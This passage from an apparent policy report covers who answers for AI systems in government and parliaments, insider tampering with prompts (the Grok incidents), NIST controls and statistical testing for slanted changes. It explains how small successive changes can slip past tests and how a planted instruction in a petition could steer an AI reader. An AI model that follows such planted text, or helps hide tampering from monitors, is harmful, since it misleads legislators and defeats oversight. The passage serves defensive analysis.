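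The taskforce asked whom a court could order to pay. Its answer is good for the patient, who can sue a hospital with money and need not trace the fault through four companies. The committee was concerned with preventing the harm and with people who never learn that AI was involved. Its complaint about passing on liability still stands after the taskforce's analysis, because the right to a contribution comes from a 1978 statute under which the parties can exclude such claims in their contract, so a public body with a weak negotiating position may sign the right away. A person whose file got a slanted summary may also have no injury or financial loss that a private claim could compensate.

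Before the committee reported, a government witness told its inquiry that existing laws on liability and responsibility apply to AI as they do to any other statistical method, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The government's formal reply was due by 14 November 2026. It had not appeared when ten campaigners and experts complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December.

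### The engineer or the institution

Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. The forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, hold the person at the top responsible on everyone's behalf, or judge each individual by what they did.

The strongest reason to make the institution liable is that only it has the money to compensate people and the authority to switch the system off. It also chose the supplier, and either wrote the specification or neglected to. If a junior programmer sets the system to treat missing documents as suspicious because the project manager never decided how to handle them, suing the programmer would bring the claimants almost nothing, and the next manager could leave the same question undecided. It might also give engineers a good reason to keep quiet about mistakes they discover in their own prompts.

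When an institution is held liable, however, taxpayers fund the compensation, as they have for Robodebt, for Michigan's false fraud findings and, so far, for Horizon. Bovens finds individual accountability the fairest basis for penalties, since nobody can hide behind the organisation and nobody has to take all the blame for it. If only the department is liable, an official in the position of Annette Musolino, the Robodebt lawyer, loses nothing by holding back an unwelcome warning. The prospect of a personal penalty gives such an official a reason to put the warning in writing.

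Australia's public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. It could arrange penalties for those still in the service, but those who had left faced little except publicity. In the United States, officials sued for damages can usually rely on qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right, and very few such rights concern thresholds or prompts.

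The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different conduct. Institutional liability suits honest mistakes, which are probably the great majority of cases, and an employer can still discipline a careless engineer. Personal penalties make more sense for someone who conceals a change, falsifies a record or suppresses a warning they understood. Judging by Robodebt, that person is at least as likely to be a senior lawyer as a programmer.

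Either approach works better if somebody is put in charge of each important setting before anything goes wrong. The EU's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI offers a model, though it does not cover the public bodies that buy from them. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A government office could do the same on a small scale by naming one official as the owner of its fraud threshold. That official would need the authority to change the threshold and the staff to test it, or they would be blamed for a setting they could not control.

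The owner would also need to know who had changed the setting. If three engineers share one administrator account, nobody can establish afterwards which of them lowered the threshold, and a tribunal that insisted on holding one of them responsible might well choose the wrong person.

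## Insider threats and the controls against them

Someone who means harm could also hide behind a shared administrator account. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's systems or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and the people who develop the organisation's products. An engineer who wrote a ministry's prompt two years ago and has since joined another firm is therefore still an insider.

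CISA describes a malicious insider as someone who causes harm on purpose, for personal gain or out of a grievance. A negligent insider knows the rules and ignores them, for example by putting off a security update. CISA lists accidents separately, such as emailing a sensitive document to the wrong address. A compromised insider is someone whose account or trust an outsider is exploiting. CISA has no separate type for this, and counts clicking on a link in a phishing email as an accident. Security firms often treat it as a separate type, as one executive does in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). The distinction is useful because an engineer whose password was stolen may have done nothing unusual, so investigators need to look for a strange login rather than a motive.

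"Personal gain or grievance" leaves out political conviction, which seems a likely motive in politics. An engineer who makes a summariser play down the cost of bills they support earns nothing from it, and may believe they are helping.

People who act within their authority do not belong in any of these groups, even when the results are bad. Sahil Lavingia had permission to write the "munchable" prompt, the clerks of the Commons Table Office may set their own similarity cut-off, and Robodebt's averaging was government policy. A control that looks for unauthorised changes would not have flagged any of the three. It can be hard to tell whether someone acted within their authority. SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the agency's parent department. SecureWorld treats this as everyday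 insider risk, but if the exception covered the upload, the mistake was granting it, and investigating the director would not fix that.

Agencies also have a reason to use the label "insider threat" narrowly. An analyst who tells a manager that a threshold is too low is doing their job, and if the agency treats such people as threats, others will stop speaking up.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

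The best-known cases of someone tampering with a live system prompt come from a private company, Elon Musk's xAI. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions on its own site and on the social network X.

In February 2025, X users pointed out that Grok's system prompt contained a line telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people complained. Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should, but it worked only because xAI let users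 read the prompt. He did not say whether any rule required approval for such changes. If none did, the employee was arguably within their authority, and the fault lay with whoever had left the prompt open to edits.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, an unauthorised modification directed the version of Grok that replies to posts on X to give "a specific response on a political topic". For several hours, Grok's replies brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. In examples from Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, people had asked about a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had changed its name.

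This time xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, and the statement says that the change "circumvented" it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing prompts without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. It did not name those involved, say what happened to them, print the altered text or explain how the person got round the review. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI never explained how someone without authorisation had such extensive access.

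Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the person was malicious, careless or compromised. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes sceptics who doubted the explanation altogether, asking why one company had so many rogue employees and pointing to Musk's own interest in South African politics. Nobody has published evidence that Musk or another senior person ordered the change. A log held by an outside body could have settled the question within a day.

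xAI kept its first promise for a while, but not completely. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed several instructions, including one that read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts. Willison, a programmer who tracks system prompts, pointed out that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand and suggested automating the step. By the time of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which collected evidence until early June, xAI had last updated the collection in December 2025. The institute's list of what the collection contained has no prompt for Grok 4.1, the model it was assessing. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an independent tracker, also shows six months without a change.

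The institute still credits xAI with releasing its prompts regularly, but Willison wrote in 2026, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products. Willison seems closer to the truth, since a prompt from December probably did not describe what Grok was running the following June. xAI may have changed nothing in those months, but a reader of the collection cannot check.

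### Eddie Tipton's lottery code

Tipton worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for American state lotteries, and became its director of information security. Some of the games picked their winning numbers with a computer program instead of numbered balls. Some code Tipton wrote for the program took effect on only three dates a year, and only if the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening. On those evenings, he could narrow the winning numbers down to a few hundred combinations. An outside laboratory had certified the software. Tipton, his brother and a friend used the code in several states.

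Certification had missed Tipton's code, and he was caught because of a lottery ticket. In December 2010 someone bought the winning ticket for a $14.3 million Hot Lotto jackpot in Iowa and left it unclaimed for almost a year. Shortly before the deadline, a lawyer tried to collect the prize for a trust but would not say who had bought the ticket, so the Iowa Lottery refused to pay. Investigators later released security-camera footage from the shop, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. Investigators then looked for other wins by his friends and relatives, and found the code on a machine that Wisconsin's lottery had kept. Tipton confessed in 2017, was sentenced to up to 25 years in prison, and was paroled in 2022.

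Nevada had a similar case in the 1990s. Ronald Dale Harris was a programmer at the state's Gaming Control Board, where his job was to find flaws in gambling machines. He altered slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence. His scheme ended when an accomplice tried to collect a large keno win in Atlantic City.

Both men had to send somebody to a counter to collect the money. An engineer who slants a parliamentary summary doesn't have to, so the tampering could probably go on for longer. It would also be harder to profit from, which may be why well-documented cases are rare, though poor detection would explain that too.

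### What each control stops and misses

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is the usual reference for defences. Federal agencies use this catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, to choose protections for their systems. Each control has a code, such as AC for access control or CM for configuration management.

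The catalogue was written for information systems in general, so it covers prompts only if an agency decides they are part of the system. Entry CM-3, on change control, first requires the agency to define which types of change the entry covers, according to a summary in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CM-3*. An agency that lists its program code but not its prompts, thresholds and document collections could comply fully and still let a single contractor reword a prompt.

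**Least privilege**, entry AC-6, gives each account only the rights its holder needs. A caseworker can read summaries but not edit the prompt, and the contractor who maintains the search tool cannot change the fraud threshold. This leaves fewer people who could do harm and fewer accounts worth stealing. If the Post Office had applied least privilege to its supplier, Fujitsu, someone would have had to justify the company's remote access to branch accounts. The control does not stop people whose job is to edit the prompt from misusing that access. Rights also tend to accumulate as staff move between jobs, and AC-2, the entry on accounts, helps with this. NIST tells agencies to notify account managers when someone leaves or changes role, expects extra scrutiny of requests for administrator rights, and lists shared accounts among those an agency may want to ban.

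**Separation of duties**, entry AC-5, means that the engineer who writes a change does not also approve it. Its purpose, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion". Under the same entry, staff who administer access should not run the audits. The control stops a person acting alone, like the xAI employee in February 2025, but fails if two people cooperate. Two engineers at a small supplier who share a manager and a deadline may approve each other's work without conspiring. Separation also depends on the checker being honest, as Nevada found with Harris.

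**Change control with two reviewers** adds a written record. Under CM-3, somebody proposes a change, reviewers consider its effects and approve or reject it, and the agency keeps the decision on file. CM-5 limits who can make the change, and its optional dual authorisation requires two qualified people. For a government prompt, one reviewer could be an engineer and the other the official who owns the policy, since an engineer may not notice that a new line determines who gets an inquiry. These reviewers would almost certainly have stopped an instruction to ignore sources critical of the company's owner. They would be more likely to pass "keep financial details brief", which sounds like style advice but could remove the cost of a bill from every summary. Reviewers who get 30 changes a week will skim them. A system also needs a way to make urgent repairs at night, which an insider can misuse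 unless somebody reviews each repair the next morning.

Two reviewers are also a weak check on their own boss. If the head of the agency wants a slanted prompt, refusing could hurt the reviewers' careers. The record will at least show who asked for it and who agreed to it.

**Signed releases** guard against changes that bypass the reviewers. Once the reviewers approve a version of the prompt, the release system uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from its exact text. The live system checks the signature before loading the prompt and rejects any text that doesn't match, even if only a comma is different. NIST covers this in CM-14, on signed components, and in an addition to SI-7 on code authentication. Signing might have blocked the Grok change of May 2025 if the person bypassed review by editing the live prompt, though xAI has not said that this is what happened. A signature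 proves only that the text matches the approved version, so Tipton's certified program would have carried a valid one. Anyone with the key can sign any text, so the engineers who write the prompts should not hold it.

A public fingerprint could solve the problem Willison found with xAI's published prompts. The system would automatically publish a short code computed from the prompt it was running, and anyone could compare that with the code for the prompt on GitHub. A ministry that wanted to keep its prompt secret could publish only the fingerprint, so outsiders would know when the prompt had changed but not how.

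**Logs held by someone else** fall under entry AU-9, which protects audit records from alteration and deletion. Engineers' actions are logged automatically on a system that another team or an outside auditor runs, so the engineers cannot edit the log. It does not block any action, but it deters people who know about it and lets investigators establish who did what, provided that someone reads it and nobody shares accounts. If an outsider has stolen an engineer's password, the log will show the engineer's name, so investigators should treat the name as a starting point. Logs also do not record requests made outside the system, such as a phone call asking for the change.

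**Staff vetting**, entry PS-3, requires an agency to screen people before giving them access and to screen them again under conditions it sets. Another entry, PS-7, extends the agency's security requirements to outside suppliers' staff. Vetting can reveal a hidden criminal record or a financial interest in the outcome, but not what somebody will decide to do three years later. CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide therefore adds advice on hostile departures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. If a ministry also vetted engineers for their political opinions, it would remove the colleagues most likely to notice a slant in its favour.

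**Protected reporting** has no entry in SP 800-53. The closest controls are an addition to AT-2, which trains staff to recognise and report signs of an insider threat, and PM-12, which requires a programme to handle such cases. Neither protects the person who makes the report. Reporting is the only control of the seven that can catch two colluding reviewers, or an authorised setting that is causing harm, because it depends on someone knowing what is going on and doesn't require a rule to have been broken. Annette Musolino, the Robodebt lawyer, had that knowledge but also knew that nobody wanted to hear it.

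California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 now forbid companies that build the most advanced models from retaliating against covered employees who tell the authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. These companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. An employee who noticed that a parliamentary summariser was leaving out costs would probably get no help from either law, since a biased summary is not a catastrophic risk, though general whistleblower laws might apply.

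AI developers' whistleblowing policies vary widely. The Future of Life Institute gave nine developers scores out of 10 on 29 features of a good policy. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI, which has no public policy, averaged 1.0, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai got zero. The institute gave a zero where it found no information, so a low score may partly reflect secrecy. None of the nine got any marks for monitoring for retaliation in the year after a case closes, when an employer could quietly drop a contractor from the next project. An agency choosing a supplier could ask for this monitoring in the contract.

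### What before-and-after testing can detect

An agency can also look for tampering in a system's output. Suppose an office tracks how often its system's bill summaries mention a cost to taxpayers, and about half do. Before accepting a new version, the office compares the rate in 400 summaries from the old version with the rate in 400 from the new one. Even if nothing has changed, the two rates will usually differ a little by chance, just as two runs of 400 coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads.

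The typical size of that chance difference is the standard error. For a rate p and n outputs from each version, it is

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.5 and n at 400, the standard error is √(0.5 / 400), or about 3.5 percentage points. If nothing has changed, the difference will be smaller than 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time, so a shift has to exceed about 7 points to stand out at the 95% level. With 10,000 outputs from each version, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the limit to about 1.4.

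| Outputs from each version | Shift needed when the rate is near 50% | Shift needed when the rate is near 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |

The last column looks better, but a rate near 2% would have to roughly double before a test of 400 outputs picked it up.

These limits also slightly overstate the test's sensitivity. If the true shift is exactly 7 points, the measured difference will fall below the limit by chance about half the time. For the office to catch a shift in four tests out of five, the shift must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 10 points with 400 outputs and 2 points with 10,000.

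A patient insider can exploit this by making a series of small changes. A test of 400 has only a 29% chance of detecting a change that lowers the rate from 50% to 45%. If the office compares each version only with the one before, three such changes in a row have about a one-in-three chance of all going undetected, and the rate will then be 35%. With little extra work, the office should also compare every new version with an approved reference version. That test would almost certainly detect a drop from 50% to 35%.

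Running the same documents through both versions also helps, because the office can ignore every document whose result stayed the same. Suppose only 40 of 400 summaries differ in whether they mention the cost. If the change were neutral, about 20 would have gained a mention of the cost and 20 would have lost one. A split of 27 to 13 is enough to stand out from chance. That is a net shift of 3.5 points, half the size that two separate samples would need. An office that tracks 20 measures should expect about one false alarm per test at the 95% level, so it can rerun a suspicious measure on fresh documents before accusing anyone.

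Even a very large sample of outputs can miss a change that applies only in rare cases. If 1% of bills concern housing, a line in the prompt that removed the cost from every housing summary would lower the overall rate at which summaries mention cost by half a point, too little to detect even with 10,000 outputs. Testing housing bills separately would easily reveal the change, but the office would have to think of housing first. Tipton's code is an extreme example, because a laboratory could have tested millions of draws on an ordinary day and found them random. Testing cannot replace review, since a person reading the prompt would spot a line about housing in seconds. But someone with access to a model's training could also give it hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, and neither reading the prompt nor ordinary testing would be likely to find it.

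Testing is most useful for catching unintended changes, such as a supplier's update that moves several rates at once. It also helps against a careless insider, who has no reason to keep a change small.

### When the administrator is an AI agent

Some organisations now give administrator rights to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing files or changing settings. CISA defines an insider as a person, which excludes agents. On 9 September 2026 it published the first new edition of its guide since 2020. The AI material in the guide covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees but, as SecureWorld points out, not the risk from AI systems that hold access rights.

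Two of the security executives SecureWorld interviewed think AI agents should count as insiders. Rex Booth of SailPoint would class them with contractors and vendors. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust warned that companies give agents broad and often permanent permissions, and that an agent can then go beyond its task without any person intending harm. Both firms sell products for managing access, so they have an interest in the problem being large. But an agency could apply Haber's remedies with the tools it already has. He recommends least privilege, access rights that last only as long as the task, and continuous monitoring of what the agent does.

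SP 800-53 can accommodate AI agents better than CISA's definitions can. Its account rules already cover service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, so an agency can give each agent its own account, name an official who answers for it and limit what it can change. Separation of duties needs more thought, because if one agent rewrites a prompt and another running on the same model approves it, they may share the same blind spots. At least one reviewer should therefore be a person. An outsider can also compromise an agent without stealing a password, if the agent obeys an instruction the outsider has planted in a document it reads.

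The harder problem may be the number of changes to review. An engineer might propose two changes to a prompt in a week, while an agent told to improve the summaries could propose 50 in a day, each with a sensible reason. If two officials each spent ten minutes on every change, reviews would take each of them more than eight hours a day. The agency would have to limit how many changes the agent may propose, or accept that most of them will go unread.

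## AI advisory systems in legislatures and who runs them

A parliament may not have two officials to spare for reading prompt changes, whether an engineer or an AI agent proposes them. In May 2026 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, brought officials from 23 parliaments to Rome to compare their experience with AI. According to its summary of the meeting, *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), only a few parliaments had created jobs dedicated to AI, and in most, staff handled AI on top of their existing work.

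### What parliaments use AI for

The most complete figures come from the World e-Parliament Report 2026, which the IPU published in November. It covers 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries and two supranational parliaments, according to the IPU's web page *Artificial intelligence*. In the survey's preliminary data, 88% of parliaments reported using AI. This figure presumably counts a chamber that uses AI only to transcribe its debates the same as one whose members read AI summaries of bills.

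COSAC, a conference of the parliamentary committees that deal with EU affairs, surveyed EU parliaments and received answers from 36 respondents early in 2026, counting the European Parliament. COSAC (2026) lists 17 that used commercial or externally developed tools and 12 that had built their own. Finland's parliament and the European Parliament did both, so 27 of the 36 (75%) were using AI. Another four were considering it, and five had no plans to use it.

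Eighteen respondents named drafting or summarising as a purpose of using AI, 16 named research or finding information, 14 named translation, and 11 named transcription. Only five used AI to analyse legislative proposals, and none used it to manage letters from citizens.

Some of these uses are easy to check. Anyone can compare a transcript with the recording, for example. Others look clerical but affect what members notice. Both French chambers use AI to sort amendments, and the Italian Senate has a program called GEM for managing, analysing and editing them. If such software puts an amendment in the wrong group, members may read it beside unrelated text and miss its effect. The Italian Senate worries that AI could help members obstruct business, presumably by producing amendments faster than anyone can deal with them.

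### Which unit is responsible

COSAC also asked who was in charge of AI. Matching those answers with the lists of chambers that use it gives this picture:

| Who is responsible for AI | Respondents | Of these, already using AI |
|---|---|---|
| An existing department | 15 | 13 |
| A dedicated AI team | 10 | 9 |
| No unit yet, but under consideration | 3 | 3 |
| No unit | 8 | 2 |

Most chambers without a responsible unit have little work for one yet. The exceptions are Sweden and Malta in the last row, and Hungary, Portugal and the Polish Sejm (the lower house) in the row above. Malta's parliament uses outside tools to analyse legislative proposals and track EU law, but has no unit or designated person in charge of them.

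Of the 25 respondents that described an existing unit, 22 said it developed or coordinated AI tools and 20 said it drafted the internal guidelines or strategy, so at least 17 units do both. That is natural in a small institution, but it means the people who configure the tools also write the rules for using them. Members are often not involved. Eighteen respondents had trained staff in AI, but only seven had trained both staff and members.

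Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, makes a similar complaint about the World e-Parliament Report, which treats members as champions and users of technology but gives responsibility for AI mostly to staff. The report concedes that accountability "remains largely unaddressed". Rey would let IT teams choose cloud services and the administration choose document-management software, but would involve members in any decision about AI that helps with research, drafting bills or communicating with voters. The boundary is not always obvious. For example, the 80% similarity setting in the House of Commons looks administrative but affects which questions clerks hold back.

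### The European Parliament's EPGenAI Hub

The European Parliament is building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, because its members (MEPs) and staff were already using public chatbots. By July 2026, about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of staff, used AI every day, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anyone who pastes an unpublished amendment into a public chatbot gives the text to an outside company. Committee chairs were also worried about the chatbots' output. Translators faced a surge of amendments, many in a recognisable style, and some cited laws that did not exist.

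The Hub will give users access to several models in one place. Collins (2026), in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*, lists Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and ChatGPT, Mistral Small from the French company Mistral, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* explains that the test version contains Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small, and reaches ChatGPT and Claude through external calls. The first three are open-weight models, which an organisation can download and run on its own computers. They run inside the Parliament, so a draft typed into them need not leave the building. Text sent to ChatGPT or Claude does leave, though a contract can limit what the supplier does with it.

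The commercial models are generally more capable than those a parliament can easily run itself. An MEP with a confidential draft may therefore have to choose between a more capable model and a safer one. Whoever configures the Hub can make that choice for everyone by setting a default model or blocking certain documents from being sent to external models.

In July the Parliament was testing the Hub and thought it might begin the rollout as early as September. It was still developing the platform in early November, according to *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026). At a meeting on AI reported that week, Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, told MEPs that they must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision. She said AI could help to draft amendments but could not replace debate or the critical thinking that complex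 legal decisions need. She also wanted the Parliament to be open about its use of AI so that citizens could hold MEPs to account.

Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, said an AI tool had given an MEP incorrect legal advice, and the Parliament's legal experts needed two days to show that it was wrong. His administration is now writing guidelines that ask people to be open about using AI, keep confidential documents off public platforms and check all output thoroughly. Since 2024 staff have had to disclose when they use AI for their work, but MEPs have no such duty for speeches or amendments. Binding rules for MEPs might require a change to the Rules of Procedure, which the Committee on Constitutional Affairs would first have to consider.

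The Hub should reduce leaks, but it would not have prevented the bad legal advice, because the same models can make the same mistake through an official channel. It may make some users less careful, if they assume that somebody has checked a tool with the Parliament's name on it. It also concentrates the power to steer users, because a system prompt for the whole Hub would reach MEPs from every political group at once, whereas people who choose their own chatbots work under different companies' hidden instructions.

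### Answers from parliament's own records

General chatbots are unreliable on parliamentary facts that change from day to day. For example, they may give an outdated answer or a guess about what stage a bill has reached. The POPVOX Foundation uses the term "institutional AI" for systems that look up such answers in a parliament's own records. Rey says the Parliament of Mauritius already does a version of this.

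The IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 26* reports that the National Assembly of Mauritius wrote a framework defining roles, ethical principles and ways of managing risk before it deployed a generative AI portal and a system that transcribes speeches for Hansard, the official record of debates. Staff who used to type up speeches now spend more of their time checking the software's transcripts. The Assembly is also piloting access in English, French and Mauritian Creole. An outside body, the United Nations Development Programme, is a key partner in the work.

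Suppose a member of such a parliament asks, "Has the finance minister promised to review the fuel levy?" The answer can come with a link to the speech, so the member can check it in a minute, which is an advantage over a general chatbot. But the answer can't be more accurate than the record. If the transcription software dropped the word "not" from the minister's reply and no one noticed, the system would report a promise that the minister had refused to make, with a link to an official document that appeared to confirm it.

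A parliament's records also slant toward the government, which in most parliamentary systems introduces the majority of successful bills and writes the notes explaining them. A member who asks an AI system why a bill is needed will get the government's reasons unless the system's collection also holds committee evidence, opposition speeches and audit reports. The system is therefore much more reliable on what has happened to a bill than on its merits.

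Mauritius followed the order recommended by the World e-Parliament Report: rules first, then data, then technology. But Unathi Thosago, chief information officer of South Africa's parliament, argued at a conference in Brussels that parliaments should work on all three together so that they do not fall behind in any. Rey mostly sides with Thosago, because AI can itself help to digitise old records and label bills consistently, so a parliament that waited for perfect data would give up one of the quickest ways of getting it. That argument is convincing for a tool that labels old bills, where staff can correct mistakes before anyone relies on them, but weaker for one that briefs members before a vote.

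### The tools Congress approves

The US Congress has no single technology department. In the House of Representatives, the Chief Administrative Officer runs the computer systems and decides which AI tools staff may use, under the supervision of the Committee on House Administration. In the Senate, the Sergeant at Arms does this, and the same office is also responsible for security.

In June 2023 the Chief Administrative Officer of the U.S. House told staff that they could use only one chatbot, the paid version of ChatGPT, and only for research and evaluation, with its privacy settings on and no sensitive data. In March 2024 the House barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because its cybersecurity office thought the tool might send House data to unapproved cloud services. The House adopted a general AI policy that September. A year later Speaker Mike Johnson announced that up to 6,000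 staff would get a version of Copilot with stronger data protection in a one-year pilot.

The Senate went through similar stages. At the end of 2023 the Sergeant at Arms's office let aides try ChatGPT, Microsoft's chatbot and Google's Bard, again only for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data. In March 2026 the office's chief information officer issued a short memo approving ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, Bard's successor, for official work.

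The House's reversal on Copilot shows that these offices mainly examine where a product keeps its data. Over 18 months, the House had obtained a version of Microsoft's product that kept House data in an approved place, but the product had not become politically fairer. Checking data storage first is sensible, but a senator's aide can't learn from that check what a summary of a 900-page spending bill will leave out.

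The House also has a specialised tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which has been open to all its staff since 2022. It takes a bill's instructions, such as "strike paragraph (3) and insert the following", and shows how existing law would read afterwards. The Clerk of the House, who keeps the chamber's records, runs the tool, and the software firm Xcential helped to build it. Errors in its output are easier to find than errors in a briefing on whether the bill is wise, because a lawyer can apply the same instructions by hand, and no such method exists for checking the briefing.

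Each chamber elects the officer who approves its AI tools, and in practice the majority party's leaders choose the candidates. The majority also has most of the seats on the committees that supervise the officers. The officers normally serve both parties, and nobody has shown that either has approved or refused an AI tool for partisan reasons. But a minority aide who suspected a slant in the approved assistant would have to complain to an office whose head the other party had picked.

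### Small teams, suppliers and members who buy their own

One parliament at the Rome meeting said its provider had switched off a model two weeks earlier, and staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. The IPU treats this mainly as a problem of supplier reliability, but a small team in a hurry will probably test whether the new model works before it checks whether the summaries have changed. If a parliament runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the company that made the model cannot switch it off, but someone still has to maintain it.

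Parliaments in smaller and poorer countries have the least freedom to choose. The least digitally mature parliaments have almost no rules or structures for AI. Officials from Pacific parliaments told an IPU webinar that technical staff often do not help write specifications or evaluate bids, and that administrators make the main decisions before anyone consults them. Knowledge of suppliers tends to rest with individual staff, so the parliament loses it when they leave.

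Members can buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, a complication that ministries rarely face. These purchases fall outside the institution's contracts and data-handling arrangements. Several parliaments in Rome described having to take on unexpected purchasing responsibilities. A finance ministry can tell its staff to cancel a subscription, but a parliament's administration has much less authority over an elected member. The member may also have a decent reason for the purchase. For example, an opposition member might prefer a tool that no official chosen by the majority can configure.

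Staff and members also use personal accounts and unapproved tools without telling anyone, which the IPU calls "shadow AI" and considers pervasive. In its summary, the IPU argues against simply banning the practice, since widespread use can mean that the official tools don't meet people's needs. One institution built a library of tested connections and let unofficial tools plug into those. This gives the institution some control over the data the tools can reach, but none over the instructions inside them. A parliament also cannot check a tool's summaries against its prompt if it does not know that the tool exists.

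Parliaments have begun to try out AI agents, which will need more supervision than earlier tools. The officials in Rome discussed the danger of planted instructions. Parliaments are unusually exposed to it because they invite strangers to send in petitions and written evidence and are supposed to read them. A company's lobbyist could write in a submission that any AI system should describe the company's proposal as widely supported.

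### Rival parties on one network

Everyone in a ministry formally works for the same minister, but the people who share a parliament's computers belong to rival parties, and each party has drafts, negotiating positions and legal advice that it must keep from the others. The system therefore has to keep rival offices out of each other's files, as well as keeping outsiders out, while letting those offices see the committee papers they share.

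Officials in Rome discussed AI office assistants that can search everything a user has access to and might therefore put unpublished committee material into a text meant for publication, in breach of parliamentary rules. Staff could label sensitive documents so that the assistant ignores them, but this depends on everyone labelling documents consistently, and working drafts and emails are the hardest material to keep in order.

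The US Senate Judiciary Committee had a serious leak long before legislatures had AI assistants. In November 2003 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Times* published extracts from memos in which Democratic staff discussed how to oppose President George W. Bush's judicial nominees. The committee's Republican chairman, Orrin Hatch, asked the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, William Pickle, to investigate, and Pickle reported in March 2004.

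Both parties' staff kept their files on one committee network. In 2001 an inexperienced system administrator set up accounts without restricting access to their folders, so anyone on the network could read many of them. Jason Lundell, a clerk on the Republican staff, watched an administrator work on his computer and realised he could open the Democrats' folders himself. Between late 2001 and the spring of 2003 he copied thousands of files. Investigators found 4,670 of them, most of which appeared to come from Democratic staff. He passed material to Manuel Miranda, a Republican lawyer on the committee who later worked for the Senate majority leader.

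Miranda maintained that he had done nothing wrong, because the files were unprotected and so nobody had broken into anything. He resigned in 2004. Federal prosecutors looked into the case, but no charges followed.

The administrator made a mistake and meant no harm. The two men who exploited it were authorised to use the network but not to read their opponents' files. All three were insiders under CISA's definition. Reading the files took some effort and at least some awareness of whose they were. If an AI assistant were connected to the same badly configured drive, a Republican aide could ask it for the main arguments about a nominee and receive a paragraph based on a Democratic strategy memo without opening a folder. If the assistant didn't show its sources, the aide might not know where the arguments came from. The Democrats would find this just as hard to notice as the original leak,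 which they learned of from newspapers about two years after it began.

### When the executive runs the computers

Legislatures investigate governments that employ far more engineers than they do. Using the government's platform might be cheaper and technically safer for a small parliament. But if Albania's parliament wanted to examine tenders that Diella had helped to evaluate, it could hardly rely on an assistant run by the government agency that launched Diella.

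The CIA's dispute with the Senate Intelligence Committee is the best-documented example of what can happen. From 2009, committee staff studied the agency's detention and interrogation programme. The CIA would not send its records to the Senate, so staff read more than six million pages at a CIA site in Virginia, on a network the agency had set up and ran. Part of the network was for the committee's own work.

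The CIA also supplied a search tool. According to agency records that later became public, the tool did not enforce the network's access rights for several years, so a search could return documents the user was not supposed to see. Committee staff found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms of the programme. The agency said it had never meant to share them. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said staff had found the drafts with the CIA's tool, and that the agency had earlier cut off the committee's access to hundreds of documents.

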